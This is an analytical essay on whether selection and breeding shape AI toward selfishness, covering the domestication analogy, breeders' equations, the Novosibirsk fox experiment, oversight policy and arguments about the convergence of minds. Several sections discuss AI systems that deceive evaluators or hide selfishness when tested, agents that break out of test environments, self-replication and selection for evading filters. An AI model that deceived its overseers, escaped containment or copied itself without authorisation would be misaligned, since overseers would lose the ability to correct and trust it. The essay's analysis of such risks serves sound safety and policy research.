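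The argument depends mainly on who does the selecting, and the other dimensions support it less. Bacteria often pass genes to one another, yet natural selection still produces resistant strains, and a large change in design can be a change for the worse. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of changing what he means by natural selection partway through his argument. They say he defines it broadly enough to include breeding, then draws a conclusion about selfishness that biology supports only for blind selection.

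### Domestication

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. House cats only partly qualify, since most choose their own mates. Animals that escape and breed on their own have gone feral.

When humans control reproduction, competition can reward the opposite of selfishness. Breeders of many kinds of dog favoured meekness and obedience, and if a dog attacked humans, people killed it or kept it from breeding. Boudry and Friederich argue that breeders' taste already explains spaniels' cute ears, so they find it gratuitous to describe the ears as a scheme by spaniel genes to get themselves copied.

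Boudry and Friederich think AI is in the same position as dogs, whose breeding people control. People at OpenAI decided what to build and release as GPT-5; GPT-4 did not produce it by copying itself and competing in the wild. Even when developers run an evolutionary algorithm, they decide when to start, stop or change it. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to weed out systems that show signs of deceit or power-seeking.

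A domesticated animal or AI system isn't necessarily safe. Some breeders have selected dogs for viciousness, and an army could select AI systems for lethality while controlling every copy. The claim is only that results follow the breeders' wishes, which is reassuring if the breeders want good things and can tell whether they got them.

Competition between breeders might still push them all towards dangerous products. Boudry and Friederich reply that flying has become much safer over decades of competition between airlines, because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. But plane crashes are obvious and fairly easy to trace to an airline, and customers can punish only the failures they notice. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI can fail in more ways than a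 reactor or an aircraft, and that engineers understand it much less well.

Their treatment of self-improving AI is less convincing. They argue that if AI systems took over their own development, selection still wouldn't be blind, because the systems would plan their successors. That may be true, but people would no longer be doing the planning. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models agents that generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. When learning works well enough, these agents adapt faster than populations that rely on natural selection or on inheriting what their parents learned. If the agents test against the wrong target, generating more variants only leads them to the wrong behaviour sooner, even as their measured performance rises.

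In that model, a lineage does best when the share of its members who choose an action equals the probability that the action succeeds. Suppose the action succeeds 70% of the time, but the agents are tested as if it succeeds 50% of the time. The agents then settle on an even split and lose about 8% of their possible growth in every generation. Lo and Zhao find that natural selection on real outcomes can eventually correct such an error, but perhaps slowly.

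### What selection keeps in machine learning

The engineer Eric Drexler, known for his early writing on nanotechnology, has reached similar conclusions by asking what the selection process keeps. An animal passes on its genes only if it lives long enough to reproduce, so all its abilities evolved to serve survival and reproduction. In machine learning, selection acts on different units, according to Drexler's *The Resource Frame* (2026). Training keeps parameter settings that reduce a network's errors, and researchers keep the architectures, datasets and training methods that yield useful systems. None of these steps rewards a particular running system for continuing to exist, and a company can delete a model while still using the method that produced it.

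A dead animal contributes nothing to later generations, whereas a network that does badly in training still produces the error signal used to improve its next version. Drexler thinks the default product is "responsive agency", meaning a system that applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or role.

Drexler likens this to breeding domestic animals, which tends to make them less fit for the wild. Dairy cows give far more milk than their wild ancestors did, and they need people to look after them. Language models are a more complicated case because they learn from the writing of humans, evolved creatures who value their own lives and seek power. A model can mimic these traits when the context calls for it, but Drexler thinks such mimicry is easier to change than a drive that underlies the whole system.

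He worries more about selection for pleasing people. Social media companies kept full control over their algorithms' reproduction and selected them for engagement. The algorithms produced engagement, but also addiction and polarisation.

Drexler also argues that one design that stays steerable is enough to refute the claim that all sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerously autonomous. The logic is sound, but the existence of a safe design is little evidence of which designs developers will choose. He grants that reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, can produce self-preserving behaviour in some settings, as can profit-seeking. An evolutionary search can also supply the pressure toward such behaviour that he finds missing from ordinary training. In Tierra, for example, programs left descendants only if they copied themselves before the reaper deleted them.

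### How far a breeder can move a population

Animal breeders have a formula for what one generation of selection can do. The selection differential, $S$, is the amount by which the chosen parents exceed the population's average on some trait. The heritability, $h^2$, is the share of the variation in that trait that comes from genetic effects which simply add up, and which offspring therefore inherit predictably. The response $R$, the change in the average from one generation to the next, is

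$$R=h^2S.$$

Suppose a breeder scores animals for docility. The average is 50, and the parents she picks average 60, so $S=10$. If the heritability is 0.3, their offspring will average 53, a rise of 3 points. The other 7 points of the parents' advantage came from things like upbringing, luck on the day of the test, or combinations of genes that break up in reproduction.

She will also change traits that she never scored. If she selects on trait $X$, the correlated response in another trait $Y$ is

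$$CR_Y=i\,h_X\,h_Y\,r_g\,\sigma_Y.$$

The intensity $i$ is how far above average the chosen parents stand on $X$, in standard deviations. Picking the best fifth of a large population gives about 1.4. The square roots of the two heritabilities are $h_X$ and $h_Y$, and $\sigma_Y$ is the standard deviation of $Y$. The genetic correlation $r_g$ runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far the same genetic differences affect both traits. With both heritabilities at 0.3, a genetic correlation of 0.5 and $\sigma_Y=10$, the unselected trait moves by

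$$1.4\times\sqrt{0.3}\times\sqrt{0.3}\times0.5\times10=2.1.$$

If $X$ also has a standard deviation of 10, it moves by $1.4\times0.3\times10=4.2$. A trait nobody selected therefore moves half as far as the one the breeder cared about, even though she controlled every mating.

Now let $X$ be an AI system's skill at planning and $Y$ its skill at getting around restrictions. A developer can limit the rise in $Y$ by scoring systems on both skills, which will probably slow progress on $X$. But first she has to know that $Y$ matters and find a way to measure it.

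These formulas assume offspring that resemble their parents in a regular way, which AI systems that design their own successors need not do. The equation for average fitness in the model by Harris is one case of a more general result, the Price equation, which covers any trait $z$:

$$\bar z_{t+1}-\bar z_t=\mathrm{Cov}_t\!\left(\frac{f}{\bar f_t},z\right)+\sum_n x_n^{\mathrm{sel}}(z'_n-z_n).$$

The covariance term reflects the breeder's selection, which raises any trait that correlates positively with fitness, whether or not she wanted it. If half the programs have fitness 1 and the other half have fitness 3, and only the fitter half hide their mistakes, selection alone raises the share of hiders from 50% to 75%. As with fitness, the sum also depends on the successors the programs write, which the breeder doesn't control.

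### The Russian foxes

The best-known attempt to breed for docility began in Novosibirsk in 1959, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev set out to learn whether selection for tameness alone could turn foxes into something like dogs. Lyudmila Trut, who worked with him and took over after his death, described the first forty years in her 1999 article *Early Canid Domestication*.

The team started with 30 male and 100 female foxes, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. An experimenter offered each pup food while trying to stroke it, and the team graded the reaction. The team bred only the tamest foxes, usually no more than 5% of the males and about 20% of the females. They did not train the foxes and kept their contact with people short, so that differences in tameness would reflect genes more than experience.

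By the sixth generation, some pups were whimpering for attention and licking the experimenters, so the team added a new top grade, the "domesticated elite". The share of pups in this grade rose from 18% in the tenth generation to 35% in the twentieth, and to 70 to 80% after 30 to 35 generations. The institute also bred a line for aggression towards people, and those foxes became more hostile.

The team had not selected for white patches, floppy ears or curled tails, but these traits appeared in the tame line, much as they do in dogs. Belyaev and Trut saw them as by-products of selection for tameness, which would make them correlated responses.

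Kathryn Lord, Greger Larson and colleagues (2020) challenged that reading in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*. They traced the foxes' ancestry to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the late nineteenth century. The foxes were therefore not wild at the start, and some of the supposed by-products, including white patches, existed on fur farms before Belyaev began. Trut had acknowledged in 1999 that the founders were already tamer than wild foxes.

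The criticism weakens the claim that selecting wild animals for tameness produces a whole set of dog-like traits. It does much less to weaken the claim that selection changed behaviour, since the tame and aggressive lines both came from farm stock and changed in opposite directions. The second claim is the important one for Boudry and Friederich's purposes. However, the experimenters had advantages that an AI developer may not have. They could test tameness directly, and there is no sign that the foxes behaved well in order to be allowed to breed.

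### Breeding for intelligence

The April 2026 paper on evolvable AI disputed the comparison to domestication. Boudry responded with a commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*, in the same journal, and the three researchers replied in July. Both sides agree that blind selection among self-copying AI systems in the open would be dangerous, but they disagree about how close it is and how much protection breeding offers in the meantime.

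Boudry uses chess computers to answer the objection that breeding AI for cognitive ability erodes human control. Programmers have selected chess computers for strength for decades, and the machines now play far better than any grandmaster, yet they are no harder to control. He thinks a desire for dominance has to come either from a programmer or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

Chess shows that some cognitive abilities can improve greatly without any loss of control. But a chess program only chooses moves, and choosing better ones doesn't help it do anything else. An agent that writes code and plans its own work finishes tasks with the same skills it would use to get around a security rule. In the breeder's terms, the genetic correlation may be near zero for chess and well above zero for general planning, but nobody in the exchange has measured it. Müller and colleagues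 assert in their reply that there is a trade-off between usefulness and controllability, but they don't estimate how steep it is.

A system that can evade control may have no reason to. Whether it does depends largely on instrumental convergence, the argument that almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't finish its task afterwards. Boudry considers the argument weak and speculative, and he and Friederich set it aside in *The Selfish Machine?* as outside their scope. Drexler accepts it for systems that pursue final goals, but denies that AI has to be like that. The case from domestication can show that selection need not create a drive for survival, but the drive, or behaviour just like it, might still arise in another way.

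Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?* (2026), goes further and says that today's systems want nothing beyond what people have programmed into them, and sit idle until someone asks for something. Readers commenting on the essay brought up the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. People had given the agents their task, so the incident fits Boudry's claim that AI systems don't start things by themselves. But it also raises concerns about control, because it suggests that an ordinary instruction can be enough to lead capable agents to break their restrictions.

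### Many breeders or an ecology

Boudry and Friederich's view seems to require someone in charge, but the three researchers see open-weight models as closer to an ecology. They argue that later users who select for engagement or for evading filters could reintroduce selfish traits into a system that its maker bred for docility.

Boudry replies that no one was ever in charge of domestication. Medieval crops and dog breeds came from countless choices by people who followed no common plan and often didn't realise they were breeding anything. He thinks AI is less likely to converge on one dangerous type if there are many different selectors, just as dogs diverged into many breeds. A platform that breeds AI for engagement may do great harm, but he compares it to a tobacco company designing a more addictive cigarette, where the harm comes from the company's pursuit of profit.

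Dogs are a good example, but they also show the limit of the argument. Breeders selected for very different sizes and shapes, but nearly all of them wanted dogs that could live with people, and nearly all dogs can. Having many selectors produces variety only in the traits where they want different things. If most buyers of AI want agents that work longer without supervision, separate lineages will all evolve in that direction, whatever else the buyers disagree about.

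Boudry's classification is the better one. When a platform's managers lose interest in a model, they stop copying it and the copying ends, whereas a program that copies itself could continue without them. But this difference is less useful to a regulator than it sounds, because nobody can stop all the copying in a population with ten thousand breeders. The same disagreement applies to single systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine. The three researchers think it is moving towards an ecosystem, while Boudry considers it simply breeding because people chose its coding tests.

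### Judging by behaviour

Boudry largely accepts that breeders will have to judge complex AI by its behaviour, and that this carries some risk. But dog breeders worked that way for thousands of years, with no idea of genetics or embryology, and still got the dogs they wanted.

Boudry and Friederich also mention potato breeders who unexpectedly ended up with poisonous varieties after a dormant gene became active again. A bad potato variety reaches a limited number of people before anyone notices, but a developer can copy a flawed AI system to millions of users in a day, and every copy has the same flaw.

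Harris shows that if benefit to humans is correlated with fitness but not entirely predictable from it, and there is a limit to how bad the outcome can be, the benefit converges to its value at maximum fitness. Without such a limit, catastrophe can occur even while fitness reaches its maximum. A system that does one unit of good on almost every use and ten million units of harm once in a million uses has an average effect of about −9 per use, though nearly every test will show +1.

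An AI system might also recognise that it is being tested, whereas a dog doesn't know that it is taking a temperament test. Boudry and Friederich accept that a system with "situational awareness", an understanding of what it is and how people are selecting it, might hide its selfishness to pass. They reply that this objection assumes the selfishness it sets out to explain. That is a fair reply to Hendrycks, who argues that evolution would produce the selfishness, but it is weak reassurance, because the selfishness might have come from imitating human text or from ordinary training, and the breeder would then have the same trouble finding it.

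### Deception and self-interest

The three researchers think the trouble has already begun. Boudry quotes them as saying that current models show "deceptive competence" and that hidden triggers survive ordinary safety training, and he complains that they give no reference. He attributes most of the apparent deception to the models' ability to continue a story. A user who sets up a scene about a rogue AI will get text that suits a rogue AI, just as one who sets up a romance will get declarations of love.

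His fuller answer relies on the biological meaning of deception, in which the deceiver benefits and the victim loses. A moth with misleading wing markings doesn't know it is deceiving anything, but its genes spread if the markings fool a bird. Boudry sees no comparable benefit for a deployed language model, since in his view its future copies don't depend on whether it fools anyone. If anything, deception works against the model, because developers who catch it deceiving people retrain it.

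In their reply, Müller and colleagues say that deception gives an AI system leverage over people "whether evolved or emerging from training". They can accept most of Boudry's point about self-interest without weakening their argument much, since a user who acts on a false answer is just as badly off if the system had nothing to gain. The motive does matter for predicting what the system will do next. A system with a stake in the outcome should keep looking for new ways to deceive, while one that only mimics deception should stop when the context changes.

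Boudry's claim that deception brings no advantage is open to question. In Harris's model, selection favors deception wherever fooling the evaluators brings extra resources. The effect of removing deceptive systems also depends on which ones the developers can detect. Suppose that out of 1,000 systems, 100 deceive clumsily and 10 subtly, and that each round of testing removes 90% of the clumsy deceivers and 10% of the subtle ones. After one round, 10 clumsy and 9 subtle deceivers remain. Domestication has cut the share of deceivers from 11% to about 2%, but nearly half of those left are subtle, up from one in eleven.

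In that example the subtle deceivers stay at about 1% of the whole population, because surviving a test doesn't give them extra copies. If they also scored better with users or judges, they would multiply. Boudry and Friederich say that a genuinely Darwinian account needs deceit to build up over many generations while the designers fail to counter it, and that nobody has given a compelling reason to expect this. Rewards based on human approval would be one such reason, at least where deceit easily wins approval.

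### If some systems escape

Boudry's reassurance depends on people keeping control of reproduction, but in his longer essay he says it seems plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, by accident or because someone releases them on purpose. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how domestic animals and plants return to the wild, notes that domestication can limit an organism's ability to thrive there, but that many lineages have managed it anyway.

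Müller and colleagues cite two preprints as evidence that the danger is near. One reports AI systems that replicated themselves without an explicit prompt, and the other reports models that made unauthorised copies of themselves by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. Müller and colleagues say that this ability did not come from evolution but could make an ecosystem scenario possible. Recent official evaluations have generally found that leading models are getting better at the individual steps of self-replication in controlled tests, without establishing that a model could sustain itself outside those tests.

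Boudry expects an escape to start an arms race rather than end the world. People have fought computer viruses for decades, including some that rewrite their own code, and defenders have usually caught up before a virus could infect every machine. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. In a footnote, he acknowledges one exception, the large animals that human hunters drove to extinction. He replies that feral AI would face well-behaved AI working for the defenders. That would help only if the defenders' systems were about as capable as the feral ones and had stayed under control.

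The two sides also disagree about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle of the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that precaution can also harm people, and cites the opposition to nuclear power, which prolonged the burning of fossil fuels. He nevertheless agrees with them on the most urgent measure, a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild.

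### Measuring evolvability

A ban on self-replicating agents, or a rule that humans must control reproduction, needs some test of when a system falls under it. Rana and Singh propose an "evolvability risk assessment" as an addition to existing reviews of AI risk. Where a regulator would normally ask how capable a model is, they would also have her ask, "Can this system become a lineage?" She would look for five things in the model and the software around it:

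- the ability to replicate or start new instances without a person's involvement;
- prompts, memories, tools or code that persist and pass to later versions;
- ways of producing variation, such as rewriting, fine-tuning or merging models;
- selection pressures, which might come from benchmarks, user engagement, sales or success at evading controls;
- access to the outside world through browsers, cloud computing, robots or an institution's systems.

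They illustrate why this is urgent with Continual Harness, a system whose agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during a single uninterrupted run. The agent keeps its changes and builds on them, so it meets the conditions of persistence and variation. But it is still a single agent and not a population, and a checklist of this kind makes that gap easy to see.

Developers of high-impact agents would have to keep lineage records showing which prompts, memories and merged models went into each version. Before release, they would have to show that an agent can't acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. They would also have to sign each variant so they could revoke it later, keep independent logs of risky actions, and show that the agent shuts down when tested in unfamiliar conditions.

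Most of what Rana and Singh call thresholds are prohibitions or engineering requirements, and the proposal gives no figure for how much persistence or variation is too much. It would work best on companies that already keep good records. Someone who merges open-weight models at home has no reason to record the merged model's ancestry.

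## The view that evolved minds would resemble ours

A designer who can't control what an evolutionary search produces might still be able to predict it, even when the search is open-ended, if evolution tends to produce minds like ours wherever it runs. Arguments that it does come from computer science, palaeontology and neuroscience. They differ in whether they support a likeness in abilities, inner workings or motives.

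### Minsky's aliens

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argues in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (Minsky, 1985) that humans could converse with intelligent aliens because both would think in similar ways. He calls his own arguments "very weak". By intelligence he means the ability to quickly solve hard problems, such as building spaceships.

Every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials, and Minsky thinks these limits leave few good ways to organise a mind. For example, a scene with 50 features has $2^{50}$ subsets of them, about a quadrillion. An animal that stored whole scenes in memory would almost never meet the same one twice, so it couldn't learn from experience. If it instead divided scenes into objects, it could recognise a rock in a new place and use what it already knew about rocks. Minsky argues similarly for goals, which help a mind manage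 its time, and for symbols that stand for causes, which help it work out what each action will change. He also expects aliens to use one finished thought as part of another, the way a sentence can contain a clause, because the same brain machinery can then work on each part of a problem in turn.

He admits that he can't prove any of this. For example, he defends breaking a hard problem into easier ones by saying that nobody has found another idea as powerful.

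His other argument is that if two fairly simple processes produce similar results, the results will tend to be identical, because simple ideas have no close variants. His evidence is a search through Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape, one square at a time, by following a finite table of rules. Anyone can list the possible tables from shortest to longest and run each one.

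Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow examined the first few thousand machines. Some just stopped. Many erased their input, and most soon got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all kept making a string of symbols one longer, which is in effect counting. Minsky concluded that a different way of counting would appear only among far more complicated machines, so a search that begins with simple processes would find ordinary counting first.

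Arithmetic is also hard to alter. If 139 and 145 were the same number and the usual rules still applied, their difference, 6, would be zero, so 4 + 5 would equal 3 instead of 9. Such a system would be useless for counting things like sheep, because a total could be smaller than either of its parts.

The search was very small, though. Under one common way of writing the rules, there are 64 two-symbol machines with one internal state, 20,736 with two and almost 17 million with three. What counts as simple also depends on the kind of machine. Turing machines work on strings, so lengthening a string is one of the simplest useful things they can do, but something else might be simplest for a network of cells that respond to light and touch.

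Arithmetic is probably also the best case for the argument. Minsky only suspects that ideas about objects, causes and goals are equally isolated, and he expects the principle to fail for complicated ideas, which can have many variants. He adds that the principle may apply only to the early stages of mental evolution, when creatures still worry about surviving and controlling their surroundings.

Minsky therefore gives good reasons to expect shared abilities, such as counting and planning. He also gives weaker reasons to expect broadly similar inner workings, because objects, causes and goals are ways a mind represents the world. He gives no argument about motives and assumes that the aliens want to cooperate.

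### Convergence on Earth

The Cambridge palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris bases his argument on convergence, in which separate lineages evolve similar solutions. Humans and octopuses both have camera eyes, in which a lens focuses light onto a retina, but their last common ancestor lived perhaps 500 to 600 million years ago and had very simple eyes. In the Why Are We Here interview *Simon Conway Morris*, he says that something like a camera eye has evolved independently about seven times. He asks how many ways there are to fly, swim or breathe, and then, "How many ways can you think?" He suspects the number is small in every case.

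Physics explains some of this. A compound eye, such as a shrimp's, has many small lenses, and it would have to be several metres across to see as well as a human eye. Conway Morris therefore expects intelligent aliens to have camera eyes.

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould took the opposite view, arguing that if we could replay the history of life from the Cambrian period, about half a billion years ago, different accidents would lead to entirely different animals. *The Paradoxes of Evolutionary Convergence* (Conway Morris, 2022) replies to two versions of this argument.

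One objection to this view is that human evolution depended on improbable innovations, such as the complex cells that make up all plants and animals. Conway Morris answers that innovations mostly reuse parts that already exist. The proteins in eye lenses first served other purposes in micro-organisms, and many of the steps towards a nervous system took place in single-celled creatures.

The other worry is that a mass extinction could change the outcome of evolution. Conway Morris thinks it only brings the same outcome forward by about 50 million years. Mammals were already diversifying when an asteroid killed the dinosaurs 66 million years ago, although most people assume that mammals owe their success to the asteroid. He thinks a cooling climate would eventually have favoured warm-blooded animals anyway. He therefore expects that a replay of evolution would produce something like a human,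 "not identical, but very similar".

*Does evolutionary convergence prove God* (2011), a post on the evolutionary biology blog Why Evolution Is True, objects that human intelligence isn't a case of convergence because it evolved only once, like feathers or the elephant's trunk. The post attributes Conway Morris's conclusion to religious faith. He is openly Christian, but the biological argument has to be judged separately.

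He also makes the objection harder to answer by insisting that the mental gulf between humans and other animals is real. Apes and crows are clever, but he points out that even the smartest animals never speak. If clever animals have evolved several times and talking ones only once, the record supports the view that clever animals are inevitable, but not that talking ones are. He could reply that the first species to reach our level will always find itself alone. This is the same selection effect that Shulman and Bostrom described, and it makes our solitude compatible with inevitability but is not evidence for it.

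Conway Morris himself raises another difficulty, the absence of alien visitors. Many planetary systems are billions of years older than ours, and a spacefaring species could in principle colonise the galaxy in about 100 million years. If minds like ours are inevitable, visitors should have arrived long ago. He finds the usual explanations unconvincing and wonders whether the universe is more than material, but a simpler explanation is that minds like ours are rare.

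Even clear cases of convergence mostly concern what an organ or animal can do. The octopus's retina is positioned differently from ours. Some jellyfish have camera eyes but no obvious brain, and Conway Morris doesn't suppose that they see what we see.

### Physical and computational limits

Separate lineages may converge on similar designs because physics and computation rule out most others. Solé, Kempes and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems*, make this argument for everything from cells to ecosystems, though they present their proposals as conjectures. They are encouraged by cases in which someone worked out a feature of life before anyone had observed it. In 1927, for example, decades before the structure of DNA became known in 1953, the biologist Nikolai Koltsov concluded that heredity must depend on giant double-stranded molecules, with each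 strand serving as a template for a new one.

For minds, their main proposal concerns thresholds. An animal has to turn noisy, continuous signals into decisions, such as whether to flee. Solé and colleagues suggest that the reliable way to do this is with units that add up their inputs and respond only above a certain level. They use a model neuron that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts devised in the mid-twentieth century:

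$$S_i(t+1)=F\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}S_j(t)-\theta_i\Big).$$

Here $S_j$ is 1 if neuron $j$ is firing and 0 if it isn't, $w_{ij}$ is the strength of its connection to neuron $i$, and $\theta_i$ is neuron $i$'s threshold. The function $F$ equals 1 if the quantity in brackets is positive and 0 otherwise. With two inputs of strength 1, a threshold of 1.5 makes the neuron fire only when both inputs fire, while a threshold of 0.5 makes it fire when either does.

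Biologists use much the same equation for genes that switch one another on and off, and similar models for immune systems, insect colonies and bacteria that make collective decisions. Solé and colleagues also point out that the visual systems of insects and cephalopods have layered circuits resembling those of vertebrates. They suggest that complex cognition may always need several layers.

This supports a likeness in inner workings, but only in the components. McCulloch and Pitts showed that threshold units can be combined to form any logic circuit. Because the components are so flexible, they put almost no limit on what a mind made from them will think or want.

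Solé and colleagues also allow for chance. They compare some evolutionary innovations to a magnet cooling below a critical temperature. Its atoms have to line up, but they can point either way, and chance determines which. Similarly, memory and layered processing might be inevitable in evolved minds, while historical accidents determine which of several equally effective arrangements they have.

### Contravariance

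The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins have proposed a more general reason to expect similar inner workings, which they call the contravariance principle. The harder a task is, the fewer systems can do it, so the more alike any two successful systems are likely to be. A program can tell a circle from a square on a plain background by detecting corners, measuring areas or using some other trick. Most of those tricks fail if it has to recognise a thousand kinds of object in ordinary photographs.

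Limited resources also narrow the range of workable solutions. Strassen's method and AlphaEvolve's both correctly multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers, but a limit of 48 multiplications rules out Strassen's.

However, even if a problem has only a few solutions, they need not be similar. For example, the equation $x^2=1{,}000{,}000$ has only two solutions, 1,000 and −1,000, which are far apart.

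Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, try to close this gap for layered neural networks. They start with two networks that are weakly aligned, meaning that a fixed linear formula (weighted sums plus constants) converts the activity in a layer of one network into the activity in the matching layer of the other. They then ask when the networks must also be strongly aligned, with individual units matching one for one, apart from scale.

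The answer depends on what happens between layers. In many networks, each unit passes on positive signals and turns negative ones into zero, which puts a kink in its response. A linear formula of this kind can't remove a kink. So if two networks are weakly aligned both before and after this step, the kinks that matter for the task must fall in the same places, and the units that produce them must match. Yamins and Nayebi prove that

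$$\text{share of units that match}\ \geq\ \frac{m}{d},$$

where $d$ is the number of units in the first network's layer and $m$ is the smallest number that the task forces a layer of this kind to use. Suppose a layer has 100 units. If a hard task needs at least 80 of them, at least 80% must have a match in the other network. If an easy task needs only 5, the guarantee falls to 5%.

Yamins and Nayebi also prove that if two networks are weakly aligned at the last layer, and no layer contains redundant units, the earlier layers must be strongly aligned as well, except at parameter settings so rare that a random choice would almost never land on one. They conclude that artificial networks and brains are likely to converge wherever both are minimal solutions to a sufficiently hard task.

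That conclusion depends on conditions that nobody has checked. Yamins and Nayebi don't know how close real brains and trained networks come to having no redundant units, though they speculate that saving energy would push brains in that direction. Nor do they know whether training, which is far from a random choice of settings, tends to lead networks to the exceptional ones. Researchers have found real similarities between trained networks and brains, but that alone doesn't show that these theorems explain the similarities.

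The theorems also apply to systems that solve the same task. The Platonic representation hypothesis holds that networks trained on different tasks become alike because they learn about the same world. Yamins and Nayebi expect this resemblance to be much weaker, and the hypothesis so far has experimental support but no comparable proof. If an evolved mind faced different problems from ours, any resemblance to our minds would have to come from this effect.

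Under natural selection, organisms have only one task, leaving descendants. It is easy in the sense that many different solutions work, as grasses, beetles and bacteria show. The contravariance principle therefore gives more reason to expect human-like workings from a directed search for a difficult human skill than from an open-ended search, where candidates can succeed by doing something easier.

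### Cooperation and morality

Two agents with identical inner representations could still want different things, just as two people can use the same map to reach different towns. The usual argument for shared motives starts from social life instead.

Suppose two agents meet and each either cooperates or cheats. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single meeting, cheating earns more points whatever the other agent does. Now suppose that after each meeting there is a probability $w$ of another, and that one agent cooperates until its partner cheats and then never cooperates again. A partner that always cooperates can expect $3/(1-w)$ points in total, and one that always cheats can expect $5+w/(1-w)$. Cooperating does better if $w$ is above one half. At $w=0.9$, the expected total is 30 points for cooperating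 and 14 for cheating.

When agents deal with one another repeatedly, selection can favour those that remember who cheated them, return favours and punish cheats. In humans, gratitude, guilt and a sense of fairness help produce this behaviour. Supporters of convergent morality infer that any population with such repeated dealings would evolve something similar. Complex societies have evolved more than once. Conway Morris (2024), in *Meeting the Aliens*, notes that eusociality, the colony life of ants and bees, has arisen many times in insects and even in mammals.

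But the same payoffs can also keep everyone cheating. If an agent that starts by cooperating enters a population of cheats, it gets nothing from its first meeting with each partner and 1 point from each later one. At $w=0.9$, it averages 9 points with each partner, while the cheats average 10 with one another. Whether a population ends up cooperating or cheating may depend on how it started.

Cooperation of this kind also requires partners who can recognise one another and retaliate. An AI system that could reappear under a new name, or was much more powerful than people, would gain less from treating people well. Such systems might treat one another fairly and still exclude us, much as humans exclude most of the animals they eat.

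Exploitation recurs at least as reliably as cooperation. Solé and colleagues think parasites are probably inevitable in any complex evolving system, because they appear in both living ecosystems and digital ones such as Tierra. When microbes produce something the whole group can use, those that use it without contributing usually grow fastest. Multicellular organisms may have overcome this problem partly because their cells acquired traits that help them inside the group but would handicap them alone. These cells cooperate without wanting anything, so cooperative behaviour is not enough to show that a system has human-like motives.

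A more ambitious argument relies on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. If moral truths are like those of arithmetic, rational agents with different origins might discover the same ones. Conway Morris already thinks that minds discover mathematics and music rather than invent them. But agents would end up with the same motives only if moral truths exist, agents can discover them, and agents that discover them care about them.

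The comparison between morality and arithmetic is weakest on how evolved minds would discover the truths of each. An animal that miscounts the predators near its den may die, so selection favours counting correctly. It is much less clear that selection favours correct moral beliefs, especially if acting on them means helping strangers who can't return the help. Defenders can reply that reasoning evolved for other purposes but can go beyond them, as it did when humans learned to prove theorems that were of no use to their ancestors.

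Whether agents would care about moral truths is a separate dispute. If the orthogonality thesis is right, a machine might know that something is wrong and do it anyway. Some realists answer that a fully rational agent must respond to moral reasons. That makes convergence among fully rational agents true by definition. But an evolutionary search selects for success by its own criteria, and a highly capable agent might not be rational in this demanding sense.

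Even if agents converged on moral truth, their motives might not be much like ours. People disagree about morality and often fail to do what they believe is right, so a mind that knew the truth and always acted on it would be very different from most human minds.

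## The view that evolution can produce many unfamiliar minds

Minsky and Conway Morris expect evolved minds to resemble ours because they think there are few good ways to think. Other researchers believe there are a great many and that humans happen to use one of them. If these other researchers are right, a designer who loses control of an evolutionary search can't use her knowledge of people to predict what it will produce.

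### Mapping the possible minds

The philosopher and computer scientist Aaron Sloman set out this idea in a 1984 paper, *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, which Ball (2022) quotes at length in *The Book of Minds*. Sloman started from existing variation. Infants differ from adults, chimpanzees differ from mice, and two identical computers can behave very differently if they run different programs. He wanted researchers to study in detail how systems resemble and differ from each other, instead of dividing the world into things with minds and things without.

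Sloman expected researchers to find "a very richly structured space" of possible minds, with many extremes and many gaps. Ranking all minds on one scale means deciding whether a web-building spider comes above or below a squirrel that remembers where it buried its nuts, and the answer tells us little about either animal. He preferred to list what each kind of mind can and can't do, then work out which mechanisms give it those abilities.

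Sloman thought that unfamiliar minds could still be understood. In a later talk, *Can we design a mind* (2002), he argued that the possible designs have an intelligible structure, and rejected the idea that evolved minds are just tangled mechanisms that happen to keep genes going. A designer who understood that structure might predict a strange mind without relying on its resemblance to her own. But Sloman was proposing a research programme, and Ball thinks the mapping of possible minds has barely begun.

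In 2016, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan drew a map with one axis for how human-like a being is and another for its capacity for consciousness. People score high on both, a brick scores low on both, and familiar animals fall roughly in between. The map also has room for beings that are conscious but very unlike any life on Earth. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (Shanahan, 2024) calls these "conscious exotica" and gives the octopus as a mildly exotic example. A scientific report that preceded the UK's 2022 animal sentience law found with high confidence that octopuses meet seven of the eight criteria for sentience it used.

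A single axis for human-likeness can't capture large language models, because it mixes abilities with inner workings. Shanahan describes their behaviour as very human-like on the surface, but what happens underneath as "radically exotic". A model predicts the next word, and at any point in a conversation it is in effect playing a whole set of characters that would fit what has been said so far. The user can go back to an earlier point and get a different character.

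Consciousness may also vary along more than one dimension. Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, suggests that aspects of consciousness that occur together in humans could occur separately in AI. A system might be aware of its surroundings without having emotions or being able to suffer. People would probably misjudge such a system if they assumed that one of these traits implied the others.

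### A trillion bits

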